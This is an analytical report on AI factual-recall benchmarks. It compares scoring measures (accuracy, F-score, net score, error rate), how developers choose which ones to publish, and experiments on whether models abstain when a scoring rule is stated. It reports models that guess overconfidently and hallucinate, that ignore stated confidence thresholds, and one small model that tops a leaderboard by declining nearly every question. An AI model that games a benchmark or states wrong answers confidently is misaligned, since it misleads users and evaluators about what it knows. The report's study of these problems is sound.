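Haas and colleagues also relaxed the marking of numbers. SimpleQA's grader required a response to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but the new test adds an acceptable range to many of the answers. The reference figure for UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, for instance, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct. The ranges alone raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, from 56.5 to 58.4. Removing questions that leading models all answered correctly then lowered it to 55.6.

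Haas and colleagues kept Wei and colleagues' main measure, the F-score. They also published accuracy and the share of questions attempted. The error rates and net scores below are calculated from those two figures.

| Model | F-score | Accuracy | Abstained | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% | 7.2 |
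| o3 | 51.9 | 51.6% | 0.7% | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9 | 39.8% | 0.7% | 59.5% | −19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 34.4% | 3.0% | 62.6% | −28.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.3 | 32.7% | 3.6% | 63.7% | −31.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 27.8% | 3.1% | 69.1% | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6 | 17.3% | 59.6% | 23.1% | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 23.0% | 3.5% | 73.5% | −50.5 |
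| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | 12.5% | 66.1% | 21.4% | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4 | 10.2% | 57.8% | 32.0% | −21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.1 | 10.2% | 16.0% | 73.8% | −63.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on F-score, accuracy and net score, so Google's claim to first place holds on all three. It also led on the original SimpleQA, where its F-score was 4.6 points above GPT-5's. On the newer SimpleQA Verified, the lead was 3.3 points.

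On the new questions, the F-scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about four points lower than on SimpleQA, and o4-mini's was three points higher. Haas and colleagues found all four differences statistically significant. GPT-4o was one of the models used to select the questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another, which may explain part of the drop in their scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the successor of a model used in the selection, and its score fell by only 1.4 points.

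Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly equal F-scores, 28.3 and 28.2. Out of 1,000 questions, however, Opus 4 answered 192 correctly and 163 wrongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 278 correctly and 691 wrongly, one of the largest contrasts in the table. Opus 4 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.16 points. On net score, Opus 4 ranks fourth of the thirteen models, one point behind o3, but that gap is smaller than the sampling error of a net score on 1,000 questions, which is two to three points.

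Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, two months after publishing SimpleQA Verified. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports a "state-of-the-art 72.1%" on the test and calls it great progress on factual accuracy, but doesn't name the measure. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), published three weeks later, confirms that the figure is accuracy, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

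Google's switch from the F-score to accuracy did not give it a higher number to report, because a model's F-score is never lower than its accuracy. If a model gets any questions right, the two are equal only when it attempts every question. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 72.1%, so its F-score must have been at least 72.1. The switch left readers without the error rate. A model with that accuracy could have got anything from none to 27.9% of the questions wrong, so its net score could be anywhere between 44 and 72.

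Two other results suggest Gemini 3 Pro was near the bottom of that range. Its predecessor abstained on only 1.1% of the same questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's AA hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%. In its launch post, Google presented the benchmark results as evidence that the model could solve problems across many subjects "with a high degree of reliability". That description is reasonable if reliability means being right more often than other models, but misleading if it means users can count on the model to abstain rather than give a wrong answer.

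The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind launched with the data-science platform Kaggle, also uses accuracy. It tests answering from memory, with web search, about images, and from a document supplied with the question. The overall score is the average accuracy across these four parts, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. The memory part has 2,104 trivia questions answerable from Wikipedia, half of them private. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's "error rate" on this part was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Because the suite is scored by accuracy, "error rate" here probably means the share of questions not answered correctly, including abstentions. If so, replacing every wrong answer with "I don't know" would not lower it.

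A measure that counts only correct answers would not have shown the main improvement in Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, that model gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro but no more correct ones.

### Anthropic: the net score as a primary measure

Anthropic puts its tests of factual recall in the honesty part of its system cards, where the card for Claude Opus 4.5 already had a section on factual questions. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic called the net score "a primary metric" because it rewards a model for abstaining instead of guessing.

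Anthropic used three closed-book tests in English: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. Its charts show both the share of correct answers and the net score for each test. The first two tests came from outside the company, one of them from Google, a competitor, so readers can check Anthropic's account against results that others have published. They cannot do this for OpenAI's flagged conversations.

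Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before answering, had the highest net score on the three tests. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was better calibrated than previous models. Results from Artificial Analysis support that interpretation, since reasoning improved the model's net score mainly by making it decline more questions. The high net score alone would not be enough to show better calibration, because a model can also raise its score by knowing more, as GPT-4.5 did on SimpleQA while rarely abstaining.

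Anthropic also reported that when it turned up a separate setting for reasoning effort, the model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and the net score fell. The same thing happened on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test for which Google had collected questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Anthropic asked each question in the language of its article, using twelve languages in all. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and high effort had the most correct answers. With extended thinking alone, it had slightly fewer correct answers but a slightly better net score.

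A later card, for Claude Mythos Preview, again covers 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's notes on that card, gives the shares of correct answers: 60.1% on 100Q-Hard, 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. It also lists 12.9% of the 100Q-Hard answers as unsure, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. It gives no abstention figures for the other two tests, so the net score on SimpleQA Verified could be anything from 40 to 70.

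By published accuracy, Anthropic's Mythos Preview would rank below Google's older Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, with 70.2% against 72.1%. The gap is small, and the two companies may have used different prompts and graders.

### Outside figures for xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba

xAI's most favourable figure in the spring of 2026 came from Artificial Analysis, where Grok 4.20 had the lowest AA hallucination rate listed, at 17%. Zieminski observed that Grok ranked first because it abstained more often, while Claude Opus combined a low rate with high accuracy.

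Grok 4.20 answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for the older Grok 4. This limit follows from its net score, which was outside the top three in April and so no higher than the 20 of third-placed GPT-5.5. A model with Grok 4.20's AA hallucination rate of 17% reaches a net score of 20 at an accuracy of about 32%. A reader who saw only the 17% could not tell that the model answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

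DeepSeek's R1 shows the opposite pattern. In the results from Haas and colleagues, it ranked sixth of thirteen on accuracy but tenth on both error rate and net score, because it attempted 96% of the questions. When a model abstains so rarely, its accuracy nearly determines its error rate, so publishing only accuracy leaves out little. But readers can work out the error rate only if the developer also discloses the abstention rate.

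If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers during training, its accuracy rises and its error rate falls, so it looks better whichever of the measures discussed here is used. The research group Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified itself, suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct has seen the questions.

### Did the chosen measure favour the model?

Each developer may pick the measure on which its model looks best. As one test of this, the table compares seven models' ranks on accuracy, error rate and net score with the measure each developer chose. Some ranks are only bounds, because Artificial Analysis does not list every model's results for every date.

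| Model | Measure put forward | Models compared | Accuracy | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Accuracy and error rate | 4 from OpenAI, SimpleQA | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Accuracy and error rate | 7 from OpenAI, SimpleQA | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | F-score | 13, SimpleQA Verified | 1st | 5th | 1st |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | 1st | 4th or lower | 1st |
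| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Net score, with accuracy | 10 from AA-Omniscience, March 2026 | 5th | 5th | 3rd |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Errors in flagged conversations | AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | 1st | 7th or lower | 3rd |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Errors in flagged conversations | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | 3rd or lower | 3rd or lower | 1st |

Claude Opus 4.6 best fits the suspicion that developers put forward the figure that favors their model, since it ranks two places higher on net score than on accuracy. Net score favored earlier Claude models even more. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 ranked ninth on accuracy and fourth on net score. But Anthropic printed the share of correct answers next to the net score, explained its choice, and described a setting that raised the share of correct answers but lowered the net score.

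Gemini 3 Pro only partly fits this pattern. Google left out the error rate, on which at least three other models did better. It also left out the net score, which was available that same day and takes account of wrong answers, even though Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on it.

OpenAI's recent documents fit poorly with the idea that developers put forward the figures that flatter them. OpenAI could have reported first place on AA-Omniscience for GPT-5.5 by accuracy and for GPT-6 Astra by net score, but its hallucination sections rely on flagged conversations instead. The GPT-6 Astra launch tables also included Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. In April 2025, OpenAI published o3's unflattering PersonQA results.

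However, OpenAI chose which models to compare, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of measure. The GPT-4.5 charts and the GPT-5 table include only OpenAI's models, and each shows the new flagship ahead of the old one. In the SimpleQA Verified results, which include other developers' models, GPT-5 ranked third on accuracy and second on net score.

Epoch AI, which sells no language model, also preferred accuracy. It replaced Google's F-score with the share of questions answered correctly because it finds that easier to interpret. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, so its accuracy could not exceed 18%, however many it could have answered correctly. Epoch AI has since begun telling models to guess.

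By November 2026, the measures Google and Anthropic had chosen earlier no longer favored their own leading models. On AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, the measure Google had used to announce Gemini 3, but ranked third on net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score, the measure Anthropic had made primary for Opus 4.6.

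## Does the order change when the model is told how it will be scored?

On SimpleQA, a model normally sees only the question. Wei and colleagues wanted models to answer as many questions correctly as possible and skip those they were not confident about, but the prompt includes neither this goal nor how confident the model should be before answering. Whoever publishes the scores chooses the penalty for a wrong answer afterwards. AA-Omniscience's prompt includes a recommendation to decline when unsure, but it does not include a penalty either.

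### Knowledge and willingness to guess

When a model doesn't know the scoring rule, its score depends both on what it knows and on how sure it has to be before it answers. Suppose two copies of one model, which know the same facts, take a 100-question test. Each copy has a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions, a 40% chance on another 30 and a 10% chance on the last 30. The first copy answers everything and, on average, gets 51 right and 49 wrong. The second copy has had extra training to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, so it answers 40 questions and, on average, gets 36 right and 4 wrong. The first copy leads by 15 points on accuracy, but the second leads by 30 on net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

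Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removes this difference if both copies follow the rule. If wrong answers lose no points, both should answer every question and get 51 right. If a wrong answer loses one point, both should answer the same 40 questions and reach a net score of 32. Any gap that remains between two models under a stated rule comes from their knowledge, or from how well each estimates its chance of being right and acts on that estimate.

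Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has used the simplest rule of this kind when it runs SimpleQA Verified. It follows each question with a short instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". The instruction also says that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and it asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose the wording with Generality Labs after trying nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models.

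Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the 1,000 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI retested models with the instruction and withdrew their older scores. Across the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch AI's figures are now a better guide to how many facts a model can recall, but they contain almost no information about whether it declines to answer when unsure. Because the models abstain so rarely, the penalty also hardly affects their order.

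### Four leading models, with and without a rule

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues also tested rules that deduct points for errors. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions first with no scoring rule stated, then again under four stated rules, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

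*Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code, explains that one set of answers was enough for the questions without a scoring rule, because any penalty can be applied to those answers later. When the prompt states a rule, the model can change its answers in response, so each penalty needs a new run.

The rules use the reward version of the score. For a penalty of 3, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For a penalty of zero, it tells the model to make its best guess and never abstain.

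The table gives average points per question, so a score of 0.71 with no penalty means 71% accuracy. The scores for stated penalties of 3 and 9 are Kalai and colleagues' results, as reprinted in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 3 | Stated, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
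| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

With no rule in the prompt, Claude is last on accuracy but second when a wrong answer loses a point. This is because it abstained on about 33% of the questions, compared with 7% for GPT-5, 4% for Grok and 1% for Gemini, and gave wrong answers to 30%, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is only 0.02, which could be chance. It cannot overtake Gemini at any penalty, because Gemini had far more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

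When told to guess, Claude raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, while no other model gained more than a point. GPT-5's lead over Claude shrank from 12 points to 4, so about two thirds of the original gap came from Claude's reluctance to guess and the rest from questions it could not answer.

Stating the penalty of 1 in the prompt helped Grok and GPT-5 more than Claude. Compared with their scores on the bare questions, where the penalty applied but was not stated, Grok gained 0.20 points per question, GPT-5 0.13, Claude 0.07 and Gemini 0.03. GPT-5 and Grok had answered nearly all of the bare questions. Once the prompt gave them a reason to hold back, both passed Claude, which dropped from second to fourth.

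Gemini led at penalties of 0 and 1 whether or not the prompt stated the scoring rule, and it kept a narrow lead at a stated penalty of 3. At a stated penalty of 9, Claude came first and Gemini came last, and the full ranking was the exact reverse of the models' ranking by accuracy when they had to guess.

All four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 9, Claude's score of −1.01 means it answered at least 11% of all questions wrongly, and Gemini's −1.50 means at least 17%. Kalai and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, since a model that judged its chances correctly and followed the rule would not lose points on average.

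The models adjusted their answers to the rule, but not enough. With a penalty of 9, the answers they gave without being told the rule would have scored about −1.8 for Gemini, −2.3 for Claude, −3.5 for GPT-5 and −3.7 for Grok. Stating the penalty improved all four scores and moved Claude ahead of Gemini.

Kalai and colleagues warn that the comparison of models was not controlled. They used default settings, did no tuning and did not equalise costs. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the Grok runs cost about $950 and the Claude runs $154. Kalai and colleagues attribute the high overall cost to the models' reasoning, so Claude may have reasoned much less than Grok.

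It is also unclear which OpenAI model was tested. The article names GPT-5, while *Reproducing the experiments* lists GPT-5.2, with the same total cost of $2,778.56. Comparing one model with itself under different prompts is more reliable than ranking the four models, because each model's settings stayed the same across prompts.

### A check that costs accuracy only under an unstated rule

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to find out which kind of scoring encourages developers to reduce hallucinations. As an example remedy, they had each model answer a question twice and judge whether the answers agreed. If so, the first answer stood; otherwise, the model abstained. The idea is that a model tends to repeat a fact it knows and vary its answer when guessing.

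| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 to 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

On the bare questions, the check cut GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14% and Grok's from 47% to 15%. But it also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer seeking a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

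The result at a stated penalty of zero needs care because the check worked differently. The prompt had told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points. This fits their argument that a model which knows the rule can be cautious when errors lose points and guess when they do not, but the earlier loss in accuracy came from a different procedure.

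The second column also shows that a penalty is enough to reward the check, even if the prompt never mentions the penalty. Stating the rule helps by letting a cautious model avoid losing accuracy on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

The check also changed the order on the bare questions. With a penalty of 1, Claude fell from second place to last because the other models now abstained often too.

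### GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini on accuracy

Stating the scoring rule most clearly affects OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (gpt-5-thinking-mini). When OpenAI first published results for the two, o4-mini led on accuracy by two points. Kalai and colleagues ran both models again for the 2026 article, once with the questions alone and once with the instruction to guess.

| Prompt | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
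|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Bare question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was 1.6 points more accurate. Kalai and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. The ranking by accuracy therefore reversed without any penalty for wrong answers. o4-mini's lead on the bare questions came from attempting almost all of them rather than from greater knowledge.

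GPT-5-mini also gave slightly fewer wrong answers than o4-mini when both had to guess, so it scores higher on those answers at every penalty. But the two models have almost the same knowledge of these facts. They differ much more in how they behave when they aren't told the scoring rule.

The second run also shows that GPT-5-mini would have answered nearly all the questions it declined incorrectly. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When it had to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions in every 100 but gained fewer than 6 right answers.

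### Do models act on a stated threshold?

A stated rule separates knowledge from willingness to guess only if models follow it, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to choose one. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly.

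GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They added a pattern taken from its most confident answers, or the opposite pattern. The model abstained 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% of the time with the strongest push away from it.

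GPT-4o also abstained more as Kumaran and colleagues raised the stated confidence threshold step by step, but it abstained more often than the threshold called for. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers had to reword it.

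GPT-4o's net score fell from 27 when it had to answer every question to 17 when it could abstain. With the cautious prompt, it gave about 34 fewer right answers per 100 questions, so it could have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that stating a penalty for wrong answers barely changed how often models answered. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, with penalties of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, and instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

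The models' reported confidence contained useful information about their uncertainty, but the models did not use it to determine when to answer. When Wang and colleagues applied the break-even threshold to each model's reported confidence themselves, the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam improved at penalties of 10 or more.

GPT-5-mini's result is surprising because it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without being given a scoring rule. Evidently, a model can abstain often on one test and still respond little to a stated penalty on another. In contrast, the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and it is not clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

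A fuller prompt may work better than stating the scoring rule alone. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that stated the payoffs, asked for the model's confidence, and gave guidance about truthfulness and humility. This lowered the error rate on the questions the models chose to answer. The researchers also made the models guess at every question they had declined, to see whether the abstentions had replaced wrong answers or right ones.

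### The "I abstain" line

A model might abstain more under a stated rule only because the rule mentions abstaining. Moon tested this in November 2026 with small open models. The main set was 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from two older trivia tests, TriviaQA and PopQA.

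Moon used Kalai and colleagues' rule with different thresholds. In half the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

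The wording of the added line strongly affected how often the models abstained, but the threshold number had little effect. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Under the rule, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Other wording changes also had larger effects than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, and two paraphrases of the rule led to rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, without giving a threshold, led to 55% abstention.

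The models also made inconsistent choices, so the low rates without the line do not explain the failure. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at a higher one. The worst checkpoint broke this pattern on up to 40% of the questions. Moon notes that some of these reversals could come from random variation or from a rule that changes how sure the model is.

The models may have been unable to estimate their own chances of being right, so Moon showed each checkpoint its earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model told 70%, for example, should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. The average result was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

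Applying the threshold outside the model sometimes worked better than the "I abstain" line. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was true, converted the result into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. At 0.5, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The outside threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was too small to be certain. It did worse than the "I abstain" line at 0.75 when Moon set it up on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA.

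Training also failed to give reliable control over when the model answered. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples that followed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, the model answered only about 1% of the questions. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered more than 92%.

### When abstention is a sign of self-knowledge

A high abstention rate does not by itself show that a model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Moon's test of the released OLMo 3 model on 200 SimpleQA Verified questions is an extreme example. With a stated threshold of 0.75 and no "I abstain" line, the model declined 88% of the questions, and all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

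Better evidence comes from making a model guess at the questions it declined. If it tends to decline questions it would get wrong, its guesses should be right much less often than its other answers. The table compares the two for three models, using the published results. The last column estimates the share of guesses that were right by dividing the net gain in right answers by the number of declined questions, assuming that accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same.

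| Model and test | Right on questions it chose to answer | Right on questions it had declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 43% | about 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | 55% | about 27% |
| GPT-4o, multiple-choice SimpleQA | 69% | about 60% |

GPT-5-mini's abstentions are good evidence of self-knowledge, because it mostly declined questions it could not answer. Claude's are weaker evidence, but it was still only half as likely to be right on the questions it declined as on those it answered. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of its questions, including many it could have got right. Its questions had four options, which makes lucky guesses easier and raises its accuracy on both answered and declined questions, but the small difference between the two still suggests that it chose poorly which questions to decline.

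Moon's results may not carry over to the leading models. The study covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Moon lists the lack of frontier models as a limitation. On SimpleQA Verified, none of the four small released models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four models did abstain more at higher thresholds on SimpleQA. In three model families, the larger model also responded more when Moon supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, compared with 0.15 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

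Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B used the supplied probability fairly well, but on real questions with the "I abstain" line, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues also found little response in Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which are much more capable than the models in Moon's main set.

Moon's findings suggest that some of Grok's gain at a penalty of 1 in the *Nature* results may have come from the mention of abstaining, not from the penalty. Kalai and colleagues' stated rule mentions abstaining, but the bare question does not. A prompt that allowed abstention without giving a threshold, like the one Moon used, would separate the two effects. Wording cannot explain why abstention rose between the thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, because only the number in the rule changed.

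### Users rarely state a rule

People who ask a chatbot for a fact seldom tell it how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated rules have the advantage of being closer to this ordinary use. They add that such tests could also measure whether a model recognises how serious a mistake would be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. The model doesn't have to judge that seriousness itself when the prompt states the penalty.

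The results without a scoring rule are the relevant ones for someone who just types a question. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave a wrong answer 77% of the time and GPT-5-mini 21%. The two models know about the same number of facts, but that is little help to a user who gets o4-mini's extra wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues base their case for stated rules on their argument that developers choose models by test scores. Students who guess on an exam with no penalty for errors still admit ignorance in daily life, because they know when they are taking an exam. A model given only the question has no information about whether it comes from a test or a user, so choosing models by accuracy may also encourage guessing in ordinary conversations. When the scoring rule is stated in the prompt, a developer can keep a model cautious by default without lowering its accuracy ranking, as GPT-5-mini's second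 result shows.

A company that builds a product on a language model can also use a stated rule, by putting a threshold in the instructions sent with every user's question. Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce wrong answers from the leading models, though none of the four came close to the reliability that the stricter rules required. Given Moon's results and those of Wang and colleagues, the company also has good reason to check, on its own questions, that changing the threshold changes what the model does.

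## What should a wrong answer cost, and can a model win by staying silent?

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question on AA-Omniscience would have a net score of 0, because it would give no right or wrong answers. When the test launched in November 2025, that score would have put it fourth of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say the case is rare in practice. Of the models they tested, the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

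A silent model ranks either last or first on most other measures. Its accuracy and F-score are 0, the worst possible, and its error rate and AA hallucination rate are also 0, the best possible. Its precision on attempts is undefined because it makes none. Its penalised score is 0 at every error penalty L, so its rank on that score depends on how many other models score above zero.

A model scores above zero as long as L is smaller than the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones. The table lists this limit for five models that were among the leaders at different times.

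| Model | Test | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Silence scores higher when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | SimpleQA, 2024 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 0.89 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | about 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience, March 2026 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | 68 | 22 | about 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | about 59 | about 4.6 | about 13 |

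The tests differ, so the table doesn't measure progress exactly. But at a penalty of 1, a silent model would have beaten all eight models OpenAI tested in 2024, while today's leaders score far above it.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a September 2026 proposal for changing how benchmarks treat abstention, adds a model that always abstains to the 2024 SimpleQA results. That model ranks first at penalties of 1 and 2. According to the paper, this ranking is correct for making decisions but useless for measuring capability. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and every model is wrong more often than right, then nobody should consult any of them on such questions. But the result doesn't show which model knows most.

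### MiniCPM5-1B

Six months after AA-Omniscience launched, a small open model called MiniCPM5-1B declined to answer the vast majority of its questions and had a net score of −1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). The model comes from the Chinese lab OpenBMB and has one billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Models of similar size scored between −70 and −89.

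The net score of −1 and the AA hallucination rate of 1% that Jackson and colleagues listed in August imply, allowing for rounding, that MiniCPM5-1B answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly and at most about 1.5% wrongly. It therefore answered no more than about 2.5% of the questions, compared with the minimum of 42% that Jackson and colleagues had found at launch. It would still overtake Claude Fable 5, the leader on accuracy and net score at the time, at a penalty of about 3.

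A user asked on the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* whether the result was a mistake, since it put the model ahead of much larger ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who appears to speak for the developers replied that a small model can get a good rate by often refusing to answer. They said the rate isn't evidence of leading knowledge and should be read together with accuracy and the share of questions answered. For that reason, the developers had not advertised it.

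Declining nearly every question was probably sensible for MiniCPM5-1B. Qwen3.5 0.8B, a similarly small model from Alibaba, had a net score of −89, so it can't have answered more than 5.5% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B is about as accurate, answering everything would have added few right answers and around 90 wrong ones per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis called abstaining the more honest posture. The low rate is good evidence that the model seldom gives false answers on this test, but little evidence that it can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, because a program that printed "I don't know" every time would do slightly better.

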